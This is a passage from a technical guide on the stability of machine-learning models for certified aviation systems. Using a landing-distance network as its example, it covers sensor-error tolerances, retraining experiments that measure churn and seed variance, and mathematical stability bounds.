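‖x′ − x‖ = max(|v′ − v|/1, |w′ − w|/1.5)

On this scale δ = 1 for every input, and the perturbations form a box that extends 1 m/s each way in airspeed and 1.5 m/s in headwind. (The formula says "less than δ", so the edge of the box is strictly excluded, which makes no practical difference.)

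Other scales can be unsuitable without anyone noticing. Developers often rescale each input to run from 0 to 1 across its range before training. Both ranges here are 20 m/s wide, so a δ of 0.05 on the rescaled inputs is 1 m/s. This is right for airspeed but covers only two-thirds of the wind sensor's error. At a ground speed of 45 m/s, the developer would expect the true distance to shift by up to 46 metres, but sensor error can shift it by 58.

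A δ proportional to the input has a different fault, because it can be too small for some inputs and too large for others. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) illustrates a local stability check with an input box sized at 5 per cent of the input's value. That suits a sensor whose error grows with the reading. For headwind, the box would have zero width in calm air, while the real error stays at ±1.5 m/s. If the box extends 5 per cent each way, it would allow ±4 m/s at an airspeed of 80 m/s, four times the real airspeed error.

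The developer also has to decide what x and x′ stand for. If x is the true condition and x′ the reading, δ is one sensor error. If both are readings of the same landing, one may be too high and the other too low, so they can differ by twice as much. The larger value is appropriate when the concern is that a display may jump from one moment to the next. Unless otherwise stated, the calculations below compare the true condition with a reading.

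### Combining the errors

The worst case for the landing distance is an airspeed reading that is 1 m/s too high together with a headwind reading that is 1.5 m/s too low. The ground speed calculated from these readings is then 2.5 m/s too high. Engineers often use a root-sum-square combination instead, on the grounds that independent errors seldom reach their limits together in the same direction. Here it gives √(1² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.8 m/s.

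Choosing between the two also means choosing a distance measure. Replacing the maximum in the formula above with the root of the summed squares turns the box into an ellipse. The ellipse excludes the corners of the box, where both sensors are at their limits, and the largest ground-speed error inside it is exactly 1.8 m/s.

The combined error can therefore exceed the root-sum-square figure. If the two errors are independent and uniformly distributed over their ranges, it exceeds 1.8 m/s in about 8 per cent of landings. But the errors may not be independent. Some aircraft calculate headwind by subtracting ground speed from airspeed, so an airspeed reading 1 m/s too high also makes the headwind 1 m/s too high, and the two errors cancel in v − w. If a shared fault pushed the readings in opposite directions, the errors would add.

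The gap between the two methods grows with the number of inputs. For ten inputs that contribute equally, the worst case is ten times a single contribution, and the root-sum-square is about 3.2 times. The worst case is the better default because the stability definition covers every input change smaller than δ. The root-sum-square can be reasonable if the safety assessment works with probabilities and somebody has shown that the errors are independent.

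### Why the tolerance has to vary

Even a perfect model, one that returns exactly (v − w)²/4 for whatever readings it receives, changes its output when the readings change. Let s be the ground speed. In the worst case, the true distance shifts by

c = (s + 2.5)²/4 − s²/4 ≈ 1.25s + 1.6 metres

| Ground speed | True distance | Shift, worst case | Shift, root-sum-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m/s | 506 m | 58 m (11.4%) | 41 m (8.2%) |
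| 65 m/s | 1,056 m | 83 m (7.8%) | 59 m (5.6%) |
| 85 m/s | 1,806 m | 108 m (6.0%) | 77 m (4.3%) |

The perfect model would fail a fixed tolerance of 100 metres wherever the ground speed exceeds about 79 m/s. It would also fail a fixed tolerance of 8 per cent at ground speeds below about 64 m/s, which is nearly half the range. Raising these tolerances until the perfect model passes makes them too loose elsewhere. A tolerance of 108 metres is 21 per cent of the distance at the slow end, and a tolerance of 11.4 per cent is 206 metres at the fast end, almost double the shift that the sensors can cause.

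So ε has to vary over the ODD. The simplest rule is to add an allowance to the true shift. Suppose the safety assessment finds that the crew's reserve of runway can absorb another 20 metres of change. Then

ε = 1.25s + 21.6 metres

which is 78 metres at the slow end and 128 at the fast end. A coarser rule, such as the larger of 100 metres and 8 per cent, also accepts the perfect model everywhere. It is easier to explain, but it permits 42 metres of unnecessary change at 45 m/s.

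An allowance of 2E + c or more adds nothing to the accuracy requirement, because by the bound derived earlier, the output of a model with error limit E can change by at most that amount. An allowance of 20 metres therefore adds something only if E is more than 10 metres.

The tolerance need not be the same in both directions. In Ducoffe's check, the model's output must stay between two bounds that depend on x, a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x), for every point in the box around x. For landing distance, l(x) should be closer to the true distance than u(x), because an underestimate may cause an aircraft to overrun the runway, which is worse than the diversion to another airport that an overestimate may cause.

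Sometimes the safety assessment permits less change than sensor error causes in the true distance. If it allowed only 100 metres at a ground speed of 85 m/s, no accurate model could comply, and retraining would not help. The developer would need sensors with a combined error of no more than 2.3 m/s, a lower maximum ground speed or a longer runway reserve. EASA expects such a decision to involve people outside the machine-learning team. Requirements that arise under LM-02 and don't trace back to a higher-level requirement are derived requirements, and under objective DA-08 the developer must pass them back to the system's designers and its safety assessment.

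### Jumps in the correct answer

The formula for c assumes that the true distance varies smoothly. Suppose the ODD also includes wet runways, and the performance rules add 15 per cent once the water is more than 3 millimetres deep. For a landing that otherwise needs 1,806 metres, the correct distance jumps by 271 metres at that depth. An ε large enough to permit this jump is too large to be useful elsewhere in the ODD.

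One solution is to split the ODD at 3 millimetres and compare only pairs of points on the same side. Another is to remove the jump from the network by having it estimate the distance before the addition, then applying the 15 per cent in conventional software. In both cases, a depth sensor with an error of half a millimetre can still put the landing on the wrong side of the 3-millimetre limit, so the safe course is to apply the addition from a reading of 2.5 millimetres. The output still jumps, but sensor error can no longer cause the system to omit the extra distance when the rules require it.

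### Models that answer with a label

A classifier that gives more than one label on a connected domain (one that does not fall into separate pieces) must jump from one label to another somewhere, and there the stability requirement fails for every δ. More training cannot remove the jump, because even a classifier that is always right has one.

A display might show "long enough" or "too short" for a 1,200-metre runway. The correct label changes at a ground speed of 69.3 m/s. With a combined sensor error of 2.5 m/s, any landing between about 66.8 and 71.8 m/s can receive either label, even if the distance calculation is perfect. Developers have four ways to handle this.

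- **A margin** limits the requirement to points away from the boundary. Here the label must not change for any landing whose true distance is more than 88 metres from 1,200, since that is the most the sensors can shift the distance near the limit.
- **An abstention band** adds a third answer, "unsure", for estimates between 1,112 and 1,288 metres. If the distance calculation is exact, every definite answer is then correct despite the sensor errors. The cost is high, because about a fifth of the landings in this ODD fall in the band.
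- **Hysteresis** uses different switching points in each direction. The display changes to "too short" when the estimate rises above 1,112 metres, and back only when it falls below 950. The gap corresponds to about 5 m/s of ground speed, twice the combined sensor error, so readings of an unchanged landing can't make the display flicker.
- **A requirement on scores** applies δ and ε to the estimated distance before the software compares it with 1,200 metres. The label then cannot change wherever the estimate is more than ε from the limit.

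With an abstention band, the display still has to switch between "too short" and "unsure" somewhere, but that switch does less harm than a direct one. Hysteresis complicates verification because the label depends on the previous label as well as the current readings. Two aircraft in identical conditions can therefore show different labels, so a stability check has to treat the previous label as another input.

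For verification, the requirement on scores is usually the best choice, because it covers the whole ODD without exemptions. Movement toward the decision boundary shows up earlier in the raw score than in the probability that many classifiers compute from it, because the conversion flattens out near 0 and 1. In the standard two-label conversion, a raw score that falls from 10 to 5 has lost half its distance to the boundary, but the probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.993.

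### Images

A camera image may have a million inputs, one per pixel, and few ODD parameters correspond to any of them. EASA notes that developers have to define some parameters by their meaning, especially in computer vision. Fog and viewing angle, for example, change many pixels at once, and the size of the change depends heavily on how one measures it. The figures below are for an invented greyscale image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255.

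| Disturbance | Largest change to one pixel | Root of summed squares | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 2 levels on every pixel | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Whole image 10 levels brighter | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Patch of 50 by 50 pixels, changed by 200 levels | 200 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Camera turned by one pixel's width, so that 1,500 pixels along edges change by 150 levels | 150 | 5,800 | 1,500 |

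A slightly brighter image can be the same distance from the original as one with a conspicuous patch, if distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. If distance is instead the largest change to any one pixel, a camera turn that nobody would notice (a twentieth of a degree, with a 50-degree field of view) is 75 times as large as the noise.

Raising δ to 150 to include that turn would make the requirement absurd. A uniformly grey image of brightness 128 is within 128 levels of every possible image, so a stable classifier would have to give every image the same label as the grey one and could not distinguish a runway from an empty field.

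The largest change to one pixel is a good measure for sensor noise, because the camera's noise data supply δ directly. For fog, blur, brightness or viewing angle, it is better to measure the change in the condition itself. If R(p) is the image that the camera would record under conditions p, the requirement becomes

‖p′ − p‖ < δ ⟹ ‖f(R(p′)) − f(R(p))‖ < ε

where δ might be a tenth of a degree of viewing angle or 100 metres of visibility. The developer then needs a way to produce R(p). Software can brighten or blur a real photograph quite faithfully, but adding fog requires a simulation of how light scatters, and the stability result is only as good as that simulation.

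### Perturbations that cross the boundary

At the fastest corner of the landing ODD, airspeed is 80 m/s and the tailwind is 5 m/s. The worst readings there are 81 and 6.5 m/s, both outside the ODD. Read literally, the stability definition compares only points inside the ODD, so it excludes the perturbation that produces the 108-metre shift. The largest shift from that corner to a point inside the ODD is 105 metres. The two shifts differ little because the true distance varies smoothly, but a network can behave much worse just beyond the edge of its training data.

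One remedy is to design and verify the model on a wider domain than the aircraft will use. Kaakai and colleagues note that a model's ODD may be a superset of the system's domain for robustness. Widening both ranges by one sensor error on each side gives airspeeds from 59 to 81 m/s and headwinds from −6.5 to 16.5 m/s, an area about 27 per cent larger. The increase is greater with more inputs. Widening the range of each of ten inputs by 10 per cent makes the domain 2.6 times as large, and the developer needs data throughout it. Another remedy is to keep the model's domain and restrict operations to conditions at least one sensor error inside the edge, which would exclude nearly a quarter of the landing ODD.

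Many systems also include a monitor that rejects readings outside the ODD. Sensor errors will sometimes make it reject a landing that is inside the ODD or accept one that is outside. Wrongly accepting a landing is more serious, because the model then gives an answer for conditions nobody verified. A graded boundary like that of Christensen and colleagues can help, because its score falls gradually as conditions move away from the recorded data, so the system can warn the crew before conditions reach the limit.

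Data may not exist beyond the edge of the model's domain. Kaakai and colleagues describe a take-off function specified for altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Its model covers only sea level and higher because too few take-offs have been recorded below sea level. At a coastal airport, an altimeter reading a few feet too low would put the input outside the model's domain while the aircraft was still within the function's. Another component then has to take over, and if its output differs from the model's by more than ε, the function's output will jump at the handover even though the model has passed its own check.

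## Retraining the model to measure the learning algorithm's stability

Tests on one trained model can't show what another training run would have produced, so the direct way to measure the learning algorithm's stability is to train many times, make a small change each time, and compare the results. EASA's objective LM-11 requires an analysis of the algorithm's stability but doesn't prescribe a method. In its final report of May 2024, the consortium behind EASA's *MLEAP* research project rated statistical methods as suitable for this task. It rated formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, as unsuitable because a training algorithm is probably still too large for them, and it also ruled out methods that rest on expert judgement. The consortium made these assessments in advance, without test results, but no other approach is better supported.

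### Changing one source at a time

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, describe a protocol that a developer can adapt. They give each source of variation its own seed, hold every seed but one constant, and train the model R times with different values of that one. With the other sources that EASA lists, the procedure becomes:

1. Record the baseline, meaning the training set, hyperparameters, seeds, software and hardware of the model the team intends to use.
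2. Repeat the baseline run several times without changing anything. Any difference between the models then comes from the hardware and its software libraries.
3. Change one source, retrain R times, restore it, and go on to the next.
4. Change all the sources together and retrain R times.
5. Feed the same inputs, spread over the whole ODD, to every model and compare the outputs input by input.

For the network that estimates landing distance, the changes might be as follows.

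| Source | Change in each run |
|---|---|
| Replaced data points | Replace 1 per cent of the landings with new ones from the same distribution |
| Input noise | Add random errors of up to 1 m/s to the recorded airspeeds and 1.5 m/s to the headwinds |
| Label errors | Corrupt the recorded distance in as many landings as a data audit found to be wrong |
| Random seed | Start from different random weights |
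| Data order | Shuffle the landings differently |
| Optimiser | Use another standard method of adjusting the weights |
| Hyperparameters | Repeat the search for good settings from a different starting point |
| Hardware | Allow fast, non-repeatable arithmetic and change nothing else |

Hardware is on the list because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time. A computer rounds after every addition, so the order affects the last digits of the sum. Developers can usually switch this behaviour off, but the resulting slowdown varies widely. Summers and Dinneen lost about 15 per cent in speed, whereas *Randomness In Neural Network Training* reports overheads of up to 746, 241 and 196 per cent on three widely used types of graphics processor.

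The team needs to justify the size of each change, just as it needs to justify δ for the trained model. A change of seed has no size, because two seeds are either the same or different. A ranking of the sources therefore depends partly on the sizes the team chose.

Measuring the total variation requires a separate step in which everything is changed together. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) warn in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that the individual contributions are not independent, so nobody can calculate the total from them.

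### Comparing outputs as well as scores

Three measures cover most needs:

- the spread of the error, which is the standard deviation across runs of each model's average error;
- churn, the share of inputs on which two of the models give different answers, averaged over all pairs of models;
- the spread of predictions at an input x, which is the standard deviation across runs of the output f(x).

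Measuring churn in a numerical output requires a threshold, because two networks' outputs will almost never match exactly. For the landing network, a natural threshold is the 20 metres that the crew's reserve of runway can absorb. The table below shows invented results for five networks that differ only in their seeds. The middle column is a landing at 70 m/s into a headwind of 5 m/s, and the last column is the fastest corner of the ODD, at 80 m/s with a tailwind of 5 m/s.

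| Run | Average error over the ODD | Output where the true distance is 1,056 m | Output where the true distance is 1,806 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 m | 1,058 m | 1,811 m |
| 2 | 5.9 m | 1,053 m | 1,764 m |
| 3 | 6.0 m | 1,056 m | 1,838 m |
| 4 | 6.2 m | 1,060 m | 1,795 m |
| 5 | 5.9 m | 1,055 m | 1,742 m |
| Standard deviation | 0.1 m | 2.7 m | 38 m |

The algorithm is much less stable at the corner than at the ordinary landing. At the ordinary landing, the spread is under 3 metres and no two networks differ by more than 7 metres. At the corner, the spread is 38 metres and nine of the ten pairs of networks differ by more than 20 metres. Judged by average error, the algorithm still appears almost perfectly stable, because few of the test landings lie near the corner. A team should therefore report churn and spread separately for each region of the ODD, and list the inputs where the spread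 is largest.

The comparison puts a lower limit on the error without using the true distances. If two models differ by D at some input, at least one of them is wrong there by D/2 or more. Runs 3 and 5 differ by 96 metres at the corner, so at least one of them is wrong by 48 metres or more. (Run 5 is 64 metres short.) Retraining can therefore reveal errors in conditions where the team has no recorded landings. But agreement doesn't show that the models are right, since they may all have learned the same mistake from the same data.

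Accuracy hides disagreement between classifiers in the same way. Two classifiers that are each 95 per cent accurate never disagree if they make identical mistakes, but they disagree on 10 per cent of inputs if they never misclassify the same one. In general, the churn between models with error rates e₁ and e₂ can range from |e₁ − e₂| to e₁ + e₂, as long as the sum is no more than 1.

*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates the point with a hypothetical pair of models that are both 60 per cent accurate but share only 20 per cent of their predictions. That is the smallest overlap possible, since two such models must both be right at least 20 per cent of the time. In experiments on language models that they fine-tuned (trained further for a particular task), the researchers found that both the scores and the answers to individual questions varied significantly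 with the seed.

### How many runs are enough

A standard deviation calculated from a few runs is a rough estimate. If the results are normally distributed and R runs give an estimate s, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from s√((R − 1)/b) to s√((R − 1)/a), where a and b are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom.

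| Runs | True value as a multiple of the estimate | For the 38 m at the corner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 23 to 109 m |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 26 to 69 m |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.46 | 29 to 55 m |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.16 | 33 to 44 m |

Five runs can expose a serious problem, because even 23 metres is more than the allowance. They are much weaker evidence of stability, since an estimate of 10 metres from five runs is compatible with a true spread of 29 metres. Twenty runs per source is a sensible minimum for a claim of stability. Beyond that, halving the interval takes roughly four times as many runs.

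These intervals apply to an input that the team chose beforehand. If the team searches thousands of inputs for the largest spread, it will tend to pick one where chance inflated the estimate. The team can correct for this by training a fresh set of models and measuring the spread at that input again.

Results may also be far from normally distributed, for example if most runs succeed and an occasional one fails completely. It is then useful to estimate how often a run fails. If none of R runs fails, the chance of failure could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/R), at 95 per cent confidence. This upper limit is 45 per cent after five runs without a failure, 14 per cent after 20 and 5 per cent after 59.

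Twenty models make 190 pairs for measuring churn, but each model appears in 19 of them, so the pairs provide much less evidence than 190 independent comparisons would. Churn estimates also depend on the choice of test inputs. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) repeats a churn experiment with three different divisions of the data into training and test sets, training ten times per method in each. For one combination of dataset and method, the share of changed answers varied by 5.6 percentage points between divisions. The differences between methods varied less, by at most 3.9 points, because both methods were evaluated on the same test set. A team that compares two training procedures should likewise test both on the same inputs.

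### Which sources matter most

Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much each source of variation affects a model's score on five tasks, including image classification, language understanding and predicting how protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. They used 200 different seeds for each source of randomness in training. To measure numerical noise, they trained another 200 times with every seed fixed. The study took about eight years of processor time.

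Resampling the data caused the most variance. Random starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as data order. Twenty independent hyperparameter searches with each of three common methods caused about as much variance on average as the starting weights. A team that varies only the seed therefore misses much of the variation in its scores.

To measure the effect of changing the data, Bouthillier and colleagues drew each training set at random with replacement, which leaves out about 37 per cent of the examples, and tested each model on those left out. This changes the training data a lot, and it also changes the test set with every run. They found that a simple formula for the chance error of a limited test set matched the resulting spread well. Much of the apparent instability may therefore be measurement noise, so a stability analysis should keep the test inputs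 fixed.

Summers and Dinneen did keep them fixed, and looked at individual answers as well as scores. For each source or combination of sources, they trained a 14-layer image classifier 100 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. Average accuracy was about 90 per cent.

| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Average churn between two models |
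|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random alterations to training images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Hardware arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One starting weight, by the smallest possible amount | 0.21 | 10.6% |

The scores barely changed, but any two models disagreed on about one image in ten. The last row shows why all the sources of variation have similar effects. In one example, Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight in its tenth decimal place. After three passes through the data, the altered network was 41 per cent accurate and the original 31 per cent, though both reached about 90 per cent by the end of training. Training amplifies even tiny differences, so every source that affects the weights produces at least this much variation. The same tiny change left all the predictions of linear models intact, but adding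 a single layer of nonlinear functions was enough to make training unstable.

For a deep network, this means the one-at-a-time runs may all give nearly the same answer. In that case, fixing the seed but not the hardware gains almost nothing. The runs are still worth doing, because the team can act on a source that stands out from the rest, such as label errors.

Later work supports the main finding but narrows its scope. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, altered the copy slightly, and finished training both with identical data order and arithmetic. Changing one weight reliably made the copies diverge if the change came early, but not if it came later. Summers and Dinneen had found that stability hardly improved when they introduced randomness only after 50 of 500 passes through the data. However, they let the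 randomness continue to the end of training, while Kwok and colleagues disturbed the network once. Ordinary training is more like Summers and Dinneen's experiment, so Kwok and colleagues' result gives a more optimistic picture of its stability.

Kwok and colleagues also found that pre-trained networks, which have already learned from another dataset, are orders of magnitude more stable than networks with random starting weights, which helps teams that adapt an existing model. However, stability varied greatly between tasks, and more pre-training sometimes made language models less stable. The study mostly judged divergence by the distance between the weights and by whether a blend of the two networks still performed well, so it doesn't show how much churn a developer should expect.

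The closest recent parallel to the landing network is *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026), which uses simulated patients whose true risks are known. Retraining changed the average scores negligibly but individual predictions substantially. For the most flexible neural networks, changing only the seed caused about as much instability as resampling the data. This differs from the ranking of Bouthillier and colleagues, who measured scores rather than individual predictions. Increasing the training data from 500 to 5,000 examples reduced the instability under resampling in every model but did not eliminate it.

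### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Variation between models matters more in conditions that the test data hardly cover. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models can rely on quite different patterns in the data, and the usual test gives no basis for choosing between them.

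To show this, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that differed only in their seeds, and fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger pre-trained model called BiT. They then stress-tested both groups on artificially damaged images and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
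|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in scores between ResNet-50 models was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A model's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on damaged ones. Churn, the share of images on which two models disagree, rose from 16 per cent on ordinary images to 51 per cent on the ObjectNet photographs for ResNet-50 models, and from 6 to 25 per cent for BiT models.

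For aviation, the BiT results are more worrying than the dramatic figure for pixelated images. BiT is a much better model, trained on far more data, yet it still varied by 1.9 points on low-contrast images. A model that is right on only a fifth of pixelated images has already failed, and no developer would claim that it works under those conditions.

A medical experiment from the same study is closer to what an aircraft might encounter. The researchers fine-tuned ten models to detect eye disease in retinal photographs, again changing only the seed. Performance varied more between models on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two of the models also had nearly the same confidence on the familiar cameras but markedly different confidence on the new one. The new-camera set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test, but its size does not fully explain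 the difference. An airline that replaces a camera on its aircraft could see the same effect, which the original test scores would not reveal.

### The argument that variation is harmless

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, offers the strongest reason not to worry about differences in accuracy between training runs. He trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 for four different durations, 60,000 times each. With the longest training, average accuracy was 94.42 per cent, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart. To test whether the best runs were better in general, he split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that scored highest on one half scored only 0.02 percentage points above average on the other, so their advantage was almost entirely luck with particular images.

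Jordan then estimated how much the runs would differ on unlimited test data. Let n be the number of test examples and eᵢ the share of runs that get example i wrong. If mistakes on different examples are independent, chance alone gives the test error a variance of (1/n²) Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ). Whatever variance is left over reflects real differences in quality:

true variance ≈ n/(n − 1) × [observed variance − (1/n²) Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)]

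For the longest training, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points. Chance alone would produce 0.145, and the estimated true standard deviation was 0.033. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) reports the same finding for much shorter training, based on 10,000 runs at each of several settings. In every case, the true variance was at least five times smaller than the variance on the test set.

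For classifiers with two labels, Jordan estimates the variance of the test error between runs as about e/(2n), where e is the average error rate and n is the number of test inputs. The estimate assumes that the share of runs that choose a label matches the share of cases where it is correct, and that real differences in quality between runs are small. If a classifier is 95 per cent accurate on 10,000 test inputs, its accuracy should then have a standard deviation of about 0.16 percentage points between runs, even if all the runs are equally good. A much larger spread indicates that some runs really are worse.

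The first version of the paper, *Calibrated Chaos* (2023), called the variance "harmless and inevitable" in its subtitle. The later version has a more neutral title, which fits the data better. Of the 60,000 networks, 36.2 per cent classified one test image correctly and 60.7 per cent classified another correctly. The average is stable because thousands of such chance results balance out. That is enough for sorting photographs in bulk, but not for landing an aircraft, because a correct answer on one landing does not cancel an error on another.

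Jordan also found that the average itself is unstable when training sometimes goes wrong and when the test data differ from the training data. For the first case, he fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each on a small task. He estimated a true standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, whose accuracy could differ by more than 15 points between runs. For the second, he tested 1,000 image classifiers and found a true standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches. This agrees with D'Amour and colleagues, and it suggests that Jordan's reassurance is least reliable in thinly covered regions of an ODD.

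Numerical models may also behave differently from image classifiers. *An algorithmic framework for the optimization of deep neural networks architectures* (2023) describes forecasting models retrained with 80 seeds. The worst run's error was twice the best run's on one dataset and five times on another. The researchers responded by treating the seed as one more setting to optimise. Jordan's split test shows that this is risky without fresh data, because the winning seed may merely suit the test set.

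### When retraining costs too much

The landing network might train in minutes, so hundreds of runs are practical. If a vision model instead takes three days to train on one machine, 20 runs for each of eight sources and 20 more for all of them together would take 540 machine-days. The joint runs alone would take 60 machine-days.

If only one set of runs is feasible, it should be the joint set, because that captures the total variation. Bouthillier and colleagues similarly recommend randomising as many sources of variation as possible in every run when comparing algorithms. They found that this brought a low-compute estimate of average performance closer to the ideal estimate, while using a fifty-first of the ideal estimate's computation. The saving applies to estimates of performance, not churn, and the joint runs can't show which source to fix.

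Other ways of reducing computation can also give misleading results. Smaller networks are quicker to train, but they may be much less stable than the real one. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, two 6-layer networks disagreed on 20 per cent of images, while two 18-layer networks disagreed on less than 5 per cent. Shorter training also exaggerates instability. Jordan's runs of four passes through the data had 248 times the true variance of his runs of 64 passes. Branching several runs from one half-trained network underestimates instability, because it skips the early period of training, when small changes have the most effect.

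Teams that start from a pre-trained model can repeat only the fine-tuning, as long as they limit their stability claims to that stage. For part of their work on language models, D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained five models and fine-tuned each of them 20 times. This design separates the variation caused by pre-training from the variation caused by fine-tuning, and it needs only five runs of pre-training, the stage that takes more compute. A developer who buys a pre-trained model can't repeat the pre-training, and should record that the variation it causes is unknown.

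With very few runs, reporting every result and the upper end of the interval is more honest than reporting a single standard deviation. Mathematical bounds such as uniform stability, which limits the effect of replacing one training example, can make retraining unnecessary, but they rest on assumptions that few deep networks meet.

### The objection that only one model flies

A developer may reasonably ask why the learning algorithm's stability matters when only one frozen model will be on the aircraft. Durand and colleagues hold that the finished model and its certification data are sufficient, and they compare the process to certifying hardware.

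The objection is largely right for conditions that the certification data cover well. An unstable algorithm can produce an excellent model, and if the developers never used the certification data in training or selection, the measured error is valid for this model even if training happened to start from a lucky random seed.

The objection is weaker where data are scarce. At the fast corner of the landing ODD, the five networks gave distances from 1,742 to 1,838 metres, although all five had an average error of about 6 metres. If the team has no recorded landings there, it cannot use its test results to choose between the networks, and the frozen network's answer at that corner depends on the seed as much as on the data. Testing that network more thoroughly for small input changes would not reveal this, because each of the five could respond smoothly to such changes and still disagree with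 the others.

The spread between runs therefore shows how far the frozen model depended on chance, and where in the ODD. The team can use a large spread to decide where to collect more landings or which conditions to exclude from the ODD, though it doesn't prove that the chosen model is wrong. The measurement also helps when the team corrects its data and retrains. If churn between seeds is normally 3 per cent, and the corrected model differs from the old one on 3 per cent of inputs, the team has no evidence that the correction changed the model's behaviour.

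## Mathematical bounds on the learning algorithm's stability

Retraining measures variation only among the models a team actually trains. A mathematical bound uses known properties of the algorithm, such as its step sizes, to put an upper limit on the variation for every training set of a given size, without retraining. Theorists developed these bounds mainly to predict the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on its training data and its expected error in operation. The bounds give usable numbers for some simple kinds of model, but not yet for a whole deep network.

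### Uniform stability and its weaker forms

The strictest measure is uniform stability, which Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, introduced. Let S be a training set of m examples, S∖i the same set without its i-th example, and ℓ(A(S), z) the loss of the model A(S) on an example z. The algorithm has uniform stability β if

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)| ≤ β

for every training set S, every removed example i and every z. Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most 2β.

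Many reasonable algorithms fail this test. The nearest-neighbour method fails, although it is fairly stable on average, because removing one recorded landing can change its prediction at that landing's conditions by the full range of the output, so β is as large as the loss itself. Weaker forms of stability replace some of the worst cases with averages.

| Form | Training sets | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
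| Uniform stability | Worst case | Worst case |
| Data-dependent uniform stability | Average | Worst case |
| Hypothesis stability | Average | Average size of the change |
| On-average stability | Average | Average change, where rises and falls can cancel |

If a classifier's loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, removing a training example changes the loss on any input by either 0 or 1, so β is 0 only if the removal never changes whether an answer is right. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore apply the definition to a loss that rises gradually as the classifier's underlying score approaches the decision boundary.

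### Why a stable algorithm has a small generalisation gap

The argument compares a landing the model has seen with one it hasn't.

1. The training error is the average loss on landings in the training set. The expected error is the average loss on a new landing z′.
2. Swap z′ for one of the training landings and retrain. Since all the landings come from the same distribution, the retrained model's loss on z′ is, on average, equal to the original model's loss on its own training landings.
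3. The expected gap is therefore the average difference between the two models' losses on z′. Their training sets differ in one landing, so this difference is at most 2β.

The third step also shows why on-average stability is the weakest useful form. It measures this difference, which equals the expected gap for an algorithm whose output doesn't depend on the order of its data. For such an algorithm, bounding on-average stability is as hard as bounding the gap itself.

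So far the argument covers only the average over many training sets, and a developer has one. McDiarmid's inequality fills this gap. If a quantity depends on m independent examples, and replacing any one of them changes it by at most a, it exceeds its average by more than a√(m ln(1/η)/2) with probability at most η. Replacing one landing changes the expected error by at most 2β. It changes the training error by at most 2β + M/m, where M is the largest possible loss, because the replaced landing's own loss also enters the average. Setting a = 4β + M/m gives Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − η:

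gap ≤ 2β + (4mβ + M)√(ln(1/η)/2m)

The bound shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√m only if β falls as fast as 1/m. The term with M remains even if β is zero, because any finite sample of landings can be unrepresentative.

The weaker forms of stability cover more algorithms but give much looser bounds when a developer wants high confidence. Bousquet and Elisseeff also bound the gap by √((M² + 12Mmβ)/(2mη)), where β now limits only the average change in the loss on the removed example. With M = 1, m = 10,000 and β = 0.0005, this bound is 0.55 for η = 0.01 and 5.5 for η = 0.0001, which is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. Under uniform stability with the same β, the bound rises only from 0.32 to 0.45.

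### A worked example with a kernel method

A kernel method predicts from similarity. The kernel k(x, x′) is a formula that scores how alike two inputs are, and the model's output is a weighted sum of the scores between a new input and each training input. The algorithm chooses the function f that minimises the average training loss plus a penalty λ‖f‖², where the norm ‖f‖ is larger for functions that take large values or vary steeply. For this method Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that

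β ≤ σ²κ²/(2λm)

where

- σ is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the model's output (the loss must also be convex, or bowl-shaped, in that output);
- κ² is the largest value of k(x, x), the similarity of an input to itself;
- λ is the strength of the penalty, known as regularisation;
- m is the number of training examples.

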